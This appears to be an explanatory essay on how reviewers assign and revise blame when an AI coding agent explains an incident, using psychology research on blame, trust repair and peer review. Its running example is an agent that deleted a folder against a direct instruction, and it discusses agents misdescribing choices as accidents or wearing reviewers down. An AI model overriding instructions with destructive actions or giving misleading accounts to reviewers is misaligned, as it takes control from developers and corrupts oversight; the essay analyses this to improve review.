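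Reviewers may also treat two questions as one. Among jurors who favoured death early, 43.9% said they had decided guilt and punishment together, on similar grounds, compared with 17.6% of undecided jurors. The equivalent in a review is a note such as "it deleted the folder after being told not to, so this is a violation", where "violation" is supposed to mean a breach without adequate justification. The reviewer has established the breach but only assumed that it lacked adequate justification. The evidence is only a correlation and relies on jurors' accounts of their own thinking, but a supervisor can spot this sign just by reading the reviewer's notes.

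A reviewer who says that nothing could justify breaking a direct instruction resembles the jurors who considered death the only acceptable punishment. Those jurors were more likely to decide early, so there is some support for treating such a statement as a sign of a verdict reached too early. But the organisation's policy may be that agents must never override an instruction. In that case the reviewer is applying the policy correctly, and the agent's reasons can help explain the incident but can't change the verdict.

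A late change of vote on a panel is also worth questioning. The Kentucky interviews suggest that a member who switches at the last moment may be giving in to the others or trying to finish. If the member's private confidence hasn't changed, the agent's explanation probably didn't cause the switch. This evidence comes from a handful of interviews, and members can give up a lenient view in this way as easily as a harsh one.

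The speed of a verdict is a poor guide to whether it was reached too early. In the student dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people who thought longer were less likely to abandon their first choice. An unchanged verdict is also a poor guide, because the reviewer whose confidence fell from 95% to 83% and the one whose confidence fell from 95% to 93% will both tick "violation" again.

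## Asking for an explanation that bears on the judgement

A reviewer who keeps an early verdict after hearing the agent's explanation may have a closed mind, or the explanation may have included nothing relevant to the verdict. "I removed the folder because my clean-up step listed it as out of place" explains how the deletion happened but gives the reviewer no reason to judge it less harshly. Psychologists who study blame have identified the facts people look for when deciding how much blame someone deserves, and have found that people readily revise their judgements when they learn those facts late. Most of this evidence comes from very short stories about human wrongdoers. Fewer experiments concern robots, and hardly any concern software agents.

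### The questions behind a judgement of blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, distinguish blaming someone from judging that an act was wrong. People can call an act wrong without saying why, but it is socially unacceptable to say that someone deserves blame and that you can't say why. Because blame can harm the person blamed, other people expect the blamer to have grounds, which Malle and colleagues call *warrant*.

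Their *Path Model of Blame* describes how people reach the judgement, as a series of questions:

1. Did something happen that broke a norm?
2. Did an agent (a person or a group) cause it? If not, people may feel angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame.
3. Did the agent bring it about intentionally?
4. If so, what were the agent's reasons? Blame is lowest when the reasons justify the act and highest when they don't.
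5. If the agent did not intend it, should the agent have prevented it, and could the agent have done so?

Nobody answers both of the last two questions about the same event. People who think an act was deliberate then consider the reasons for it, while people who think it was an accident consider whether it could have been prevented.

The log of the deleted folder seems to settle the first two questions, because it shows that the instruction was breached and that the delete command came from the agent. If the agent can show that another program issued the command under its name, the agent is no longer to blame and its reasons are irrelevant. If a faulty script deleted the folder by accident, the reviewer has to ask whether the agent should have tested the script. The passwords matter only if the agent deleted the folder on purpose. The model implies that a late explanation will have the most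 effect when it changes the answer to an early question, and no effect when it answers a question the reviewer has no reason to ask.

Malle and colleagues argue that people can explain their judgements of blame. They cite a study in which people thinking aloud had no trouble explaining why one of two agents deserved more blame than the other. In some well-known experiments, participants insisted that an act was wrong but could not explain why, but Malle and colleagues note that those experiments asked about wrongness rather than blame. An incident form that asks only whether the agent did something wrong may therefore collect a judgement that the reviewer can't explain. If the form asks how much blame the agent deserves, and why, the agent's reasons can change the answer.

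### Ted and the man he hit

Monroe and Malle (2019), in *People systematically update moral judgments of blame*, ran six studies of how people respond when they learn such facts late. Participants read a bare report of a wrong, such as "Ted hit a man with his car", and rated how much blame the person deserved. They then learned more, for example why the person had done it, and rated the blame again.

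In Study 1, good reasons lowered blame by about 26 points, and bad reasons raised it by about 25. Apart from some exceptions in Study 2, the updated judgements largely matched those of a control group given full information from the start, so the first rating had little effect on the second. Participants across the studies included students, internet users and members of the public. The pattern held in Study 5, where participants did another mental task at the same time.

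This is the strongest evidence that late information can change a judgement. The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues found that people who receive numerical advice move on average only 39% of the way toward it, but Ted's judges ended up roughly where they would have been if they had never formed a first view. One likely reason for the difference is that an adviser's number is only somebody else's opinion, which may be worse than your own. Learning that Ted had a good reason answered a question his judges had been unable to answer, and they had no opinion of their own to weigh against it.

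### The wish to blame

Other psychologists think that people want to blame first and look for grounds afterwards. Mark Alicke developed this view in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (2000). In an earlier experiment by Alicke, participants read about a young man who caused an accident while speeding home. They judged that he played a larger part in causing the crash if he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide their anniversary present, although his errand made no difference to how the cars collided. Participants seem to have disliked the man with the cocaine and adjusted their view of the facts to fit that dislike.

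If Alicke is right, people should respond more strongly to damaging information than to mitigating information, and they should discount mitigation that arrives after they have decided to blame. The figures of 26 and 25 points count against the first prediction, but not decisively. Suppose participants began at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. A rise of 25 would take them 63% of the way to the top, while a fall of 26 would take them only 43% of the way to the bottom. It is also hard to show that the good and bad reasons in a study were equally strong.

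The comparison with the full-information control avoids both problems because the two groups used the same scale and heard the same facts. It counts directly against the second prediction. But it can't show that people give mitigation enough weight, because someone who hears everything at once may also be looking for a reason to blame. Alicke could still be right that people undervalue good reasons in general, even if Monroe and Malle are right that hearing them late makes little difference.

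Study 6 found the bias that Alicke's view predicts, but only when participants judged offenders from an out-group. In those cases, they no longer treated mitigating and damaging information even-handedly. Monroe and Malle attribute this to the demand for warrant. Someone who blames a member of their own community may have to defend the accusation to others who know that person. Fewer people will object to a careless accusation against an outsider, so the blamer has less need to be fair.

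### Why Ted's judges had it easy

Many jurors in death-penalty trials kept their early view of the punishment through a whole phase of mitigating evidence, while the participants who judged Ted changed theirs at once. The two groups were in very different positions. "Ted hit a man with his car" is so short that it obviously leaves something out, so a sensible reader will hold any opinion of Ted tentatively. The participants had held theirs for a few seconds and had not argued for it in front of anyone, and their ratings had no consequences for Ted or for them.

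The participants in Monroe and Malle's study also had no reason to doubt the mitigating facts about Ted, because the story itself supplied them, but an AI agent's explanation comes from the party under review. A reviewer who gives that explanation less weight than the participants gave the facts about Ted may be allowing for this difference.

Some reviewers are nearly in the position of Ted's judges. Someone who works through a queue of automatic alerts, each a line such as "agent deleted protected folder", knows very little about each case and has no history with it, so a good reason will probably change their judgement a lot. An investigator who has spent two days on a log, briefed a manager and drafted a report is much closer to a juror, and these studies do not show that such an investigator would be as open to an explanation.

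### Whether an AI is an outsider

Study 6 raises the worry that reviewers will treat an AI as they would a stranger from another group. One reason to expect this is that, on Monroe and Malle's account, people need grounds for blame because mistaken blame has bad consequences, and an unfair accusation against software does not hurt the software or bring friends to its defence. It may still hurt the developer who runs the agent, who then has a reason to demand grounds for the accusation.

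The evidence on how people judge machines is mixed. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025) write in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* that, across a wide range of contexts, people subject AI agents to greater moral scrutiny than humans for the same decisions. But in *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*, a talk summarising several studies, Malle reports that people blame a robot more than a human for failing to act and less for deviating from authority. The agent deviated from authority when it deleted the folder, so people might blame it less than they would blame a human colleague who ignored the same instruction.

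According to the same talk, 70% of people consider robots and AI viable targets of blame. The other 30% presumably stop at the second question of the Path Model when judging the machine, and look for a person behind it. Such reviewers treat the agent's reasons as evidence about how somebody built or instructed it, which can change their verdict on that person but not on the agent.

Reasons may also matter less when the actor is a machine. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 randomised experiments, from which the researchers concluded that people judge humans more by their intentions and machines by outcomes. If that holds for reviewers of agents, they will care less about whether the agent meant to protect the passwords than about whether it did. An agent that deleted the folder after someone had copied the passwords would get little credit for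 trying.

None of this shows that people update their blame of an AI in the lopsided way they do for an out-group. They could judge an AI more harshly overall and still update even-handedly. A reviewer might start by assigning 80 points of blame to an AI and 60 to a human, then take 26 points off either for a good reason. Testing this would require repeating Study 6 with an AI as the offender.

### Justifications from robots

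In *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, Malle and Phillips (2025) tested the effect of an explanation that names a value. They start from the fact that when two norms conflict, a robot has to break one of them, and some of the people around it will disapprove whichever it chooses.

In three experiments with 3,596 participants, justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than bare explanations did. This held even when participants morally disagreed with what the robot had done. Malle and Phillips conclude that people can blame a robot for a particular act while appreciating that it is generally competent to make such decisions.

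A review can easily miss an explanation's effect when it changes one of the reviewer's judgements but not another. Suppose a reviewer reads that the agent put the security of the passwords ahead of the instruction, thinks the instruction should have won, and ticks "violation" again. The explanation may still have changed the reviewer's view of whether the agent can be left alone with a project, because it shows that the agent noticed a real danger and weighed it. A form with only a question about the violation would record no effect, even though a second question about which permissions the agent should keep might record a large one.

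The experiments support the claim that justifications work better than bare explanations, but they don't justify using the 26 points from Ted's case as an estimate for machines. They are evidence about late explanations only to the extent that participants had already judged the robot when they received its justification. The robots in this research take on social roles among people. In his talk, Malle lists the finding for humans and robots but does not extend it to AI software.

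An earlier study found much weaker effects. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* sorted the reasons people give for a robot's behaviour into five kinds: that the action helped the robot itself, helped others, was good, was logical or was normal. A robot that had done something morally ambiguous then explained itself in one of these ways. When participants watched the robot on video, the kind of reason did not significantly affect their judgements. When the robot was in the room, the one difference was that people held it less responsible for behaviour that concerned liberty and oppression if it appealed to what was normal than if it gave another kind of reason.

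The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Malle and Phillips compared reasons that named a value with reasons that didn't, whereas the framing studies compared five kinds of reason, several of which, such as "it was good" or "it helped others", already appeal to a value. People also disapprove less of ambiguous behaviour, so any explanation has less disapproval to remove. But the framing studies suggest that an agent gains little from choosing cleverly which value to cite, and that an effect found with one kind of behaviour may not appear with every other.

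Some acts are hard to justify. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* treats a justification as an appeal to a norm that overrides the broken one, and asked people to justify different forms of deception by robots. Participants offered the fewest justifications when a robot hid something about itself, such as an ability, and were also most likely then to say that someone other than the robot was involved. A lie about the outside world is easier to excuse, because most people have told one to spare somebody's feelings. An agent that hid from its user that it could read private files would probably find that hard to justify too, whatever value it cited.

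### A reason that fits the speaker

People also judge whether a reason makes sense coming from the agent that gives it. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) showed 292 participants a picture of a human or a small robot offering them a cookie, in some cases with two dollars for eating it. The human or robot said that the cookies were left over from a meal with friends. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the story's plausibility at 5.45 for the human and 2.75 for the robot. The less plausible they found it, the more they suspected bad intentions, the less they trusted whoever was offering, and the less willing they were to eat the cookie.

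This is weaker evidence than it may sound that implausible justifications fail. Lebrun and colleagues measured plausibility but did not vary it, so people who were already suspicious of robots may have found the story implausible for that reason. The robot had also made an oddly generous offer rather than done something wrong, and there was no earlier verdict for it to overturn.

The study usefully distinguishes between a sufficient reason, which is good enough to justify the action, and a plausible one, which is believable coming from that speaker. "I couldn't bear the thought of your customers being robbed" might be a sufficient reason for deleting the folder, but few reviewers will believe it from a coding agent. "My scan found a password file in a folder with public access" is plausible because a coding agent could well have found such a file, though the claim may still be false.

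### Mistakes and choices

The best evidence on late explanations from machines comes from an experiment that measured people's opinions immediately before and after the explanation. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students, mostly Dutch, each played a scout in a simulated military mission. A partner walked ahead to detect explosives and told them where to go. Half had a human soldier as their partner and half had a four-legged robot, though an experimenter in the next room controlled both.

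Partway through each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead. It did no harm, but it showed that the partner had led the student into danger. In one mission, the partner then admitted that it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor was too weak. In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times, it acknowledged that the student had been exposed to danger.

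Students rated the partner from 1 to 5 on ability, benevolence (whether it had their interests at heart) and integrity (whether it kept to principles they could accept). They gave these ratings before the explosion, immediately after it, and after the explanation.

| Explanation and rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
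| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the partner blamed its sensor, people's opinions of its benevolence and integrity returned to about where they had started, and their opinions of its ability partly recovered. After it said it had chosen speed, their opinions of its ability recovered somewhat, those of its integrity hardly changed, and those of its benevolence fell further. So a late explanation changed people's opinions in both missions.

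Every student heard an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from walking on for a while without another explosion. That can't account for the difference between the two explanations, because each student heard both and Kox and colleagues varied which came first. The wording may account for part of that difference, since "I failed to advise you correctly" is close to an apology and the partner that chose speed said nothing comparable.

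The Path Model fits this result well. Under the error explanation, the partner had not acted intentionally, so students considered whether it could have prevented the danger, and a weak sensor suggests that it couldn't. Under the choice explanation, the partner had acted intentionally to save time, but students evidently did not accept that this was worth the risk to them.

This seems to contradict Malle and Phillips, who found that justifications restored trust even when people disagreed with the act. But the partner's justification was incomplete, because it named a value, speed, without saying why speed should come before the scout's safety. The students had also nearly walked into the explosive themselves. The developer who lost a week's work when the folder disappeared may therefore respond to the agent's priorities more like the scout than a reviewer who lost nothing and judges as an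 observer.

Kox's team had expected different results for the human and the robot, but found no difference. With 22 students in each group, they could have missed a modest one, and both partners were figures on a screen. Still, the students' opinion of the robot depended on whether it had meant to take the risk, even though the explosion was the same in both missions.

The partner fared better with students when it admitted a fault than when it defended a decision, and its rating for ability rose after it told them that its sensor couldn't detect the explosive. Some students treated the sensor as separate from the partner, even when the partner was a robot. An organisation shouldn't make that distinction, because a robot with a weak sensor will lead people into the next explosive too. If reviewers of agents respond the same way, an agent trained to please reviewers could learn to describe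 its decisions as accidents.

### Apologies, denials and promises

Robots can also try to win people back without giving a reason. The results are mixed, and most concern trust in the robot, not how much blame it deserves.

*When Robots Say No* (2025) summarises a review that compared apologies, denials, promises and explanations. None fully repaired trust in the robot's integrity, and none brought trust back to its level before the first violation. But the robot in that work kept committing new violations, so people may not have had time to recover from one before the next.

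Apologies work best when people attribute the failure to a lack of skill. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, had a robot break a promise to a human player in a competitive game and then try to make up for it. An apology could help when the player thought the robot had been incompetent. Kox and colleagues, reviewing this work, note that for failures of integrity, denial worked better in some experiments and apology in others.

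Denying an action is risky in a review because the reviewer usually has a log. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which people sometimes trusted a robot less after it denied responsibility than after it said nothing. If an agent says "I did not delete the folder" and the log contains its delete command, the reviewer has a second reason to distrust it. A denial is worth hearing only if it includes something the reviewer can check, such as the name of another program that used the same account.

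The same paper reports that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as violations accumulate, and that a robot loses more trust by breaking a promise than it would have if it had attempted a simpler repair. Coding agents are especially prone to breaking promises. An agent may promise never to delete a folder again, but unless somebody changes its instructions or permissions, it may begin the next session with no record of the promise. Reviewers should give such a promise no weight by itself, and ask what has changed to prevent a repeat.

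An organisation would also be wrong to choose whichever response restores the most trust. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* warns that an effective repair can persuade people to trust a robot that can't do the task. An apology changes nothing about the folder, the passwords or the agent's reliability, so a reviewer who softens their verdict after an apology alone has been moved by something that doesn't bear on the judgement.

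### Three accounts of the deleted folder

The agent in the running example said only that the folder held passwords exposed to the public. It could have given a fuller account in three ways, and each, if true, should change a different part of the reviewer's judgement.

The agent might give a bare explanation, such as "I deleted the folder because my clean-up step listed it as out of place." This confirms that the deletion was deliberate and cites no value that could outweigh the instruction. The reviewer should blame the agent as much as before, or slightly more if they had assumed it had a better reason. The explanation still helps whoever maintains the agent, because it identifies the step that needs fixing.

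As an excuse, the agent might say, "I meant to list the folder's contents, but the script I ran had a fault and deleted it." The reviewer should then stop blaming the agent for deliberately ignoring the instruction and ask whether it could have prevented the loss. If the agent wrote the script itself and ran it on the real project without a test, it could have, and it still deserves much of the blame, though now for carelessness. If the script came from the developer and had worked a hundred times before, the agent deserves little blame. In either case, the reviewer should not do as Kox's students did and rate the agent as more able than before. An agent that runs faulty scripts needs a safeguard whether or not it meant any harm.

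The agent might justify its action by saying, "The folder held passwords that anyone on the internet could read. I put protecting them ahead of your instruction because someone could have copied them at any moment and you were not there to ask." This is the only one of the three explanations that requires the reviewer to compare two values. If the reviewer agrees with the agent's priority, they should blame it much less, though not necessarily clear it entirely. Otherwise, they can keep their verdict and still credit the agent for noticing the danger.

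The reviewer can also predict more about the agent's future behaviour from the justification than from the excuse. An agent that deleted the folder for this reason will probably override an instruction again when it thinks security is at stake. One organisation may welcome that, and another may decide that no agent should make such a choice alone. Either can blame the agent less for this deletion and still restrict its permissions without contradicting itself.

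The question "Why did you delete the folder?" lets the agent answer in any of these ways and assumes that it meant to delete the folder. It is better to ask first, "Did you intend to delete the folder?" and choose the next questions based on the answer. If the agent says yes, the reviewer can ask what it put ahead of the instruction, why that mattered more, and what else it could have done. If it says no, the reviewer can ask what would have prevented the deletion and whose job that was. Using the same questions in every case also keeps an agent that volunteers a fluent justification from gaining an advantage over one that had an equally good reason but answered in a single line.

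## Getting a reviewer to reconsider

Even an explanation that answers the right question may reach a reviewer who has stopped weighing evidence. An organisation can't order reviewers to be open-minded, but it can change what they expect to have to do, the order in which they receive the case, whom they can question and who makes the final decision. Most tests of such procedures don't involve AI. A few use an AI that argues about the outside world, but none of those below uses an agent that defends its own action.

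### Announcing that the reviewer will have to explain

In 1983 the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave people the evidence in a criminal case, with either the incriminating or the exculpatory items first. People who expected nobody to question them gave the early items more weight. The effect disappeared among people who learned before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but remained among those who learned this only afterward.

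Tetlock and Kim found a similar pattern in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*. They showed people a stranger's answers to 16 items of a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict the stranger's answers to 16 more. People who were told at the start that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate, and judged their own accuracy more realistically, than those who were told afterwards or not at all.

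This is probably because people who expect questions look for objections while they read, so they notice the items that don't fit. Someone who hears about the questions later has already interpreted everything in light of a first view. Accountability can then make people defensive, so they think up reasons why they are right and their critics are wrong. It also matters that the reviewer doesn't know what the questioner thinks, because otherwise the easiest way to prepare is to agree.

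For the deleted folder, the reviewer should be told before opening the log that a colleague, whose opinion they don't know, will ask them to explain the verdict. The colleague has to set aside time to do this at least occasionally, because reviewers will soon ignore the announcement if nobody ever asks. Asking for a justification only when an appeal arrives is too late to help and may harden the verdict. A note such as "The folder may have held something dangerous, and I haven't checked" suggests that the procedure is working, while a note that only adds more reasons for "violation" suggests that it isn't.

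### Arguing against the first view

A reviewer who already has a view can still try to argue against it. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed in *Considering the opposite* that several biases come from people failing to think of possibilities that contradict their current beliefs. They ran two experiments with 150 people, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impression of someone's personality. Getting people to consider the opposite corrected their judgements more than telling them to be fair and unbiased.

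Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested the idea on 60 experienced mechanics and dealers. An experimenter brought each of them a ten-year-old Opel with a dent and asked what it was worth, mentioning his own guess of either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks. He asked half of them for arguments against that figure before they gave their own estimates. The experts could inspect the car and knew its age and mileage, but the guess still influenced them. Listing arguments against it reduced that influence.

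The researchers explain this the same way as the loaded-dice result. A number brings to mind facts that fit it, and listing objections brings back the facts that don't. A mechanic might also have stayed near the customer's guess out of politeness, and felt free to disagree once the customer asked for objections. To separate the two explanations, the researchers planned to check whether experts who listed more objections moved further, which wouldn't be expected if politeness were the cause.

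Simpler remedies have a poor record. Mussweiler and colleagues cite work by Wilson and colleagues in which neither a prize for accuracy nor a warning about anchoring reduced the effect, even when the warning included the direction of the bias. Adding a warning about anchoring to the incident form will probably do nothing.

A more useful line is "What would have to be true for this action to be justified, and where could you check?" The reviewer of the deleted folder might answer that it could have held malware or exposed secrets, and that a backup would show whether it did. They would then read the agent's reasons with that question in mind. The exercise takes a few minutes, and it fails if the answer is something nobody could check, such as "there may have been a good reason". Reviewers who approved an action should answer what would have to be true for it to be unjustified, or the form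 will favor leniency.

### Releasing the case in stages

Forensic laboratories have a stricter procedure, *linear sequential unmasking*, in which examiners always start with the evidence itself and see the suspect's material only later. Itiel Dror, who studies bias among forensic experts, describes it in *Biased and Biasing*. It is a remedy for the kind of error the FBI made in 2004, when it wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Official investigators blamed the error partly on circular reasoning, in which examiners let Mayfield's print guide what they saw in the one from the crime scene.

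As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains, the examiner first writes down the distinctive features of the crime-scene print. After seeing the suspect's print, the examiner may make only limited changes to those notes and must document each one. An expanded version of this procedure covers other kinds of evidence. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. A pathologist, for example, should examine the body before hearing anyone's theory of the death.

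There is better evidence for the problem than for this remedy. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found signs of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which people compared an unknown culprit's face with three possible matches. They judged a face more similar to the culprit's if they were told the software had scored it as more similar, although the scores were random, and 74% of them wrongly identified one of the three as the culprit. These results are a good reason to hold back an AI's output at first, but they don't show how many errors a staged procedure prevents.

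For the deleted folder, the reviewer could first see the instruction and the log, then the folder's contents from a backup, then the agent's reasons, and finally the agent's past record and the cost of the damage. The backup comes before the reasons because it is more objective. If it holds no passwords, the reviewer will know that before reading a persuasive explanation about them.

The forensic limit on changes suits a description of a fingerprint, which shouldn't depend on whose print the examiner sees next. It needs adjusting for AI review because an agent's reasons are supposed to be able to change the verdict. The organisation can limit how reviewers change their factual notes, such as which command ran and when, but leave them free to change their judgement. Two-step review may also lead reviewers to commit to a verdict early, which they can avoid by recording only observations at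 the early stages.

The main drawback is that somebody has to read the whole case in advance, divide it into stages and keep later material out of the reviewer's sight. The log of revisions shows whether the procedure works. If a reviewer changes the judgement at the third stage and writes "backup confirms passwords, folder was public", anyone can check the reason. The later stages may have become a formality if several hundred cases contain no revisions.

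### How often authors change reviewers' minds

Scientific peer review produces a great many late explanations. At many computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, the authors answer the reviews in a *rebuttal*, and the reviewers may then change their scores. The authors are human, but like an AI agent under review, they are defending their own work to people who have already scored it.

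Explanations offered after a reviewer has formed a view seldom change it. In *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019) studied 3,870 reviews from ACL 2018, a leading conference on language technology. After the rebuttals, 3,377 scores (87%) stayed the same, 245 rose and 248 fell. The best predictor of a change was the gap between a reviewer's score and the other reviewers' scores, which everyone could see by then. Specific and convincing rebuttals helped a little, mostly for borderline papers. Gao and colleagues suggest hiding reviewers' scores from one another, so that only the authors' response can prompt a revision.

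More recent figures are higher. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compared scores before and after rebuttal at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. In 2024, 17% of scores rose and 81% stayed the same. In 2025, 23% rose and 75% stayed the same. Few fell in either year. These changes moved nearly 20% of the papers that had been in the top 30% before the rebuttals out of that group.

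The 2025 figures also include many reviews that the authors never answered. The participation rates that Kargaran and colleagues give imply that about 30% of scores rose when the authors replied and about 4% when they didn't. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023), which analyzed an earlier ICLR, also found that reviewers revised 2.8% of the reviews that received no rebuttal. But the difference between 30% and 4% overstates the effect of replying, because authors with hopeless scores often don't reply.

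Reviewers raised their scores more often when authors backed a clarification with evidence, and left them unchanged more often after vague defences. An AI model sorted the rebuttals into these types. The results are correlations, which may arise partly because strong papers give their authors more evidence to cite.

Raising a score after a rebuttal can be a mistake, because the reviewer may be giving credit for an experiment that the authors promise but never deliver. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites an audit of ICLR 2025 in which authors made an average of 11.8 promises per paper during the rebuttal and left about a quarter of them unfulfilled in the final version. Experiments were among the most common omissions.

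### A frozen graph

The unchanged scores alone don't show that reviewers are anchored to their first opinion, because conference data include no control group that had the full information from the start. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) included such a group in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*. They asked 108 computer scientists, mostly PhD students, to review an invented paper about software that flags untrustworthy products in online shops. Half, the control group, saw the main result as an animated graph. For the other half, the animation was stuck on a frame that showed almost no improvement. After these reviewers had submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and let them revise their scores.

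The reviewers with the frozen graph initially gave the paper an average of 5.52 on a scale from 1 to 10. After seeing the working graph, they raised this to 5.91, close to the control group's 6.04. Their score for the quality of the paper's evidence, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose from 1.91 to 2.39, slightly above the control group's 2.35. Liu and colleagues found no significant sign of anchoring on either score.

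The experiment can't rule out substantial anchoring on the overall score. It measured the probability that a randomly chosen control reviewer gave a higher overall score than a randomly chosen reviewer from the other group, counting ties as half. After the revisions this was 50%, as expected without anchoring, but the plausible range ran from 40% to 61%, which includes the 59% measured before anyone revised. The result for the evidence score is firmer, since the probability fell from 64% to 49%, and its range of 38% to 59% excludes the original figure.

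The experiment is still very useful for interpreting the conferences, because it shows that the share of unchanged scores can't establish anchoring without a control group. Only 15 of the 54 reviewers who saw the frozen graph changed their overall score. The other 72% kept theirs, nearly the same share as at ICLR 2025, yet the group's final scores were close to the control group's. Most had little reason to change, because a better graph raised scores by only about half a point among those who saw it from the start. When new information justifies only a small change, many reviewers using a coarse scale will rightly make none.

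Conference reviewers could also be stubborn for reasons the experiment removed. In the experiment, the new graph was clearly better, the authors weren't to blame for the fault, no other reviewers were watching, and the experimenter personally asked for a revision. A real rebuttal may be weak, and often concerns a mistake the authors made. Reviewers may also want to look consistent in front of colleagues, or never engage with the rebuttal. At ICLR 2025, reviewers joined the discussion on only about half of their reviews.

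An agent's explanation resembles both cases. The agent, like an author, is responsible for what it did. But the claim that a folder held passwords is easy to check, like a graph that now loads properly, and reviewers may respond to it more readily than to a general defence of the agent's conduct. If reviewers keep 80% of their "violation" verdicts after the agent explains itself, a supervisor can learn little about the reviewers from that figure without a full-information control, in which reviewers see the explanation before they form a view.

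One exploratory result is at odds with the dot experiments, in which confidence made people harder to move. The 41 more confident reviewers with the frozen graph finished at an average of 6.00, the same as confident reviewers in the control group, while the 13 less confident ones finished at 5.62, against 6.15 for their counterparts in the control group. Thirteen people are too few to be conclusive, but the result is a reason not to assume that every confident reviewer is closed-minded.

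### Conversation instead of a statement

A rebuttal is usually one long statement, but in a conversation the reviewer can say what still bothers them and get an answer. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. This surprised many psychologists, who thought such beliefs served needs that facts couldn't address.

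Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment with 2,193 Americans, changing one feature at a time. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their reasons, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before the AI argued against it. Their average rating was about 81.

| What participants received | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
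| **First experiment** | |
| Full conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Warning that the AI would try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Full conversation | 14.6 |
| One message tailored to their reasons | 11.8 |
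| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI turned to stories and appeals to feeling, which did little. The other differences in the first experiment could be due to chance, but a feature that accounted for a third of the effect could have gone unnoticed. In the second experiment, 23% of those who started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it after a full conversation, compared with 1.5% after an unrelated one.

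Back-and-forth seems to matter less than one might expect. Costello and colleagues estimate that a single tailored message kept 79% of the effect of a back-and-forth conversation, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. Much of the benefit came from answering the person's own reasons with relevant facts, which can be done in one reply. Short replies, with about half as many words as long ones, worked at least as well.

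People didn't need to think they were talking to an AI, either. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the effect held when people thought they were talking to a human. A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI, not because of it. A suspected motive does make a speaker less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people rated a chatbot as less persuasive when the researchers had led them to see it as politically biased.

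The facts usually supported the AI in these experiments, whereas an agent that has deleted a folder may be wrong and has an obvious motive to defend itself. But if facts do most of the persuading, someone else can supply them. An investigator could answer the reviewer's objections from the log and the backup, and the agent would answer only questions about its own reasons. For example, the reviewer could ask it, "How did you know the folder was public?", again without mentioning the verdict.

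Conversation can also change people's minds when they have no good reason to change them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three stocks that were about equally good investments, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and rank them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to the person's demographic details and values, 59.2% reconsidered, compared with 35.0% when it didn't. The evidence and the recommendation were the same either way, and people didn't rate the personalised AI as any more correct or trustworthy.

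The agent's answer should address the reviewer's doubts about the case, and the agent should know nothing about the reviewer as a person. The drawback is mostly the time the exchange takes the reviewer, and a limit of one or two rounds would reduce that without losing much of the benefit. If a reviewer gives way after a long exchange and can't name a fact they learned from it, the agent has probably worn them down or charmed them.

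### A fresh reviewer

When the first reviewer is too committed to a verdict, someone else can review the case. The new reviewer reads the log and the agent's reasons together and has no earlier opinion to defend.

A second reviewer has less of an advantage if they know what the first reviewer decided. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes research in which fingerprint examiners tended to abandon their own earlier match after learning of an erroneous match in a previous evaluation. Liu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which 47% of expert reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from other reviewers, who were fictitious. They also cite a large randomised trial at a machine-learning conference that found no herding in reviewers' discussions, so the influence isn't universal, but hiding the first verdict takes almost no effort.

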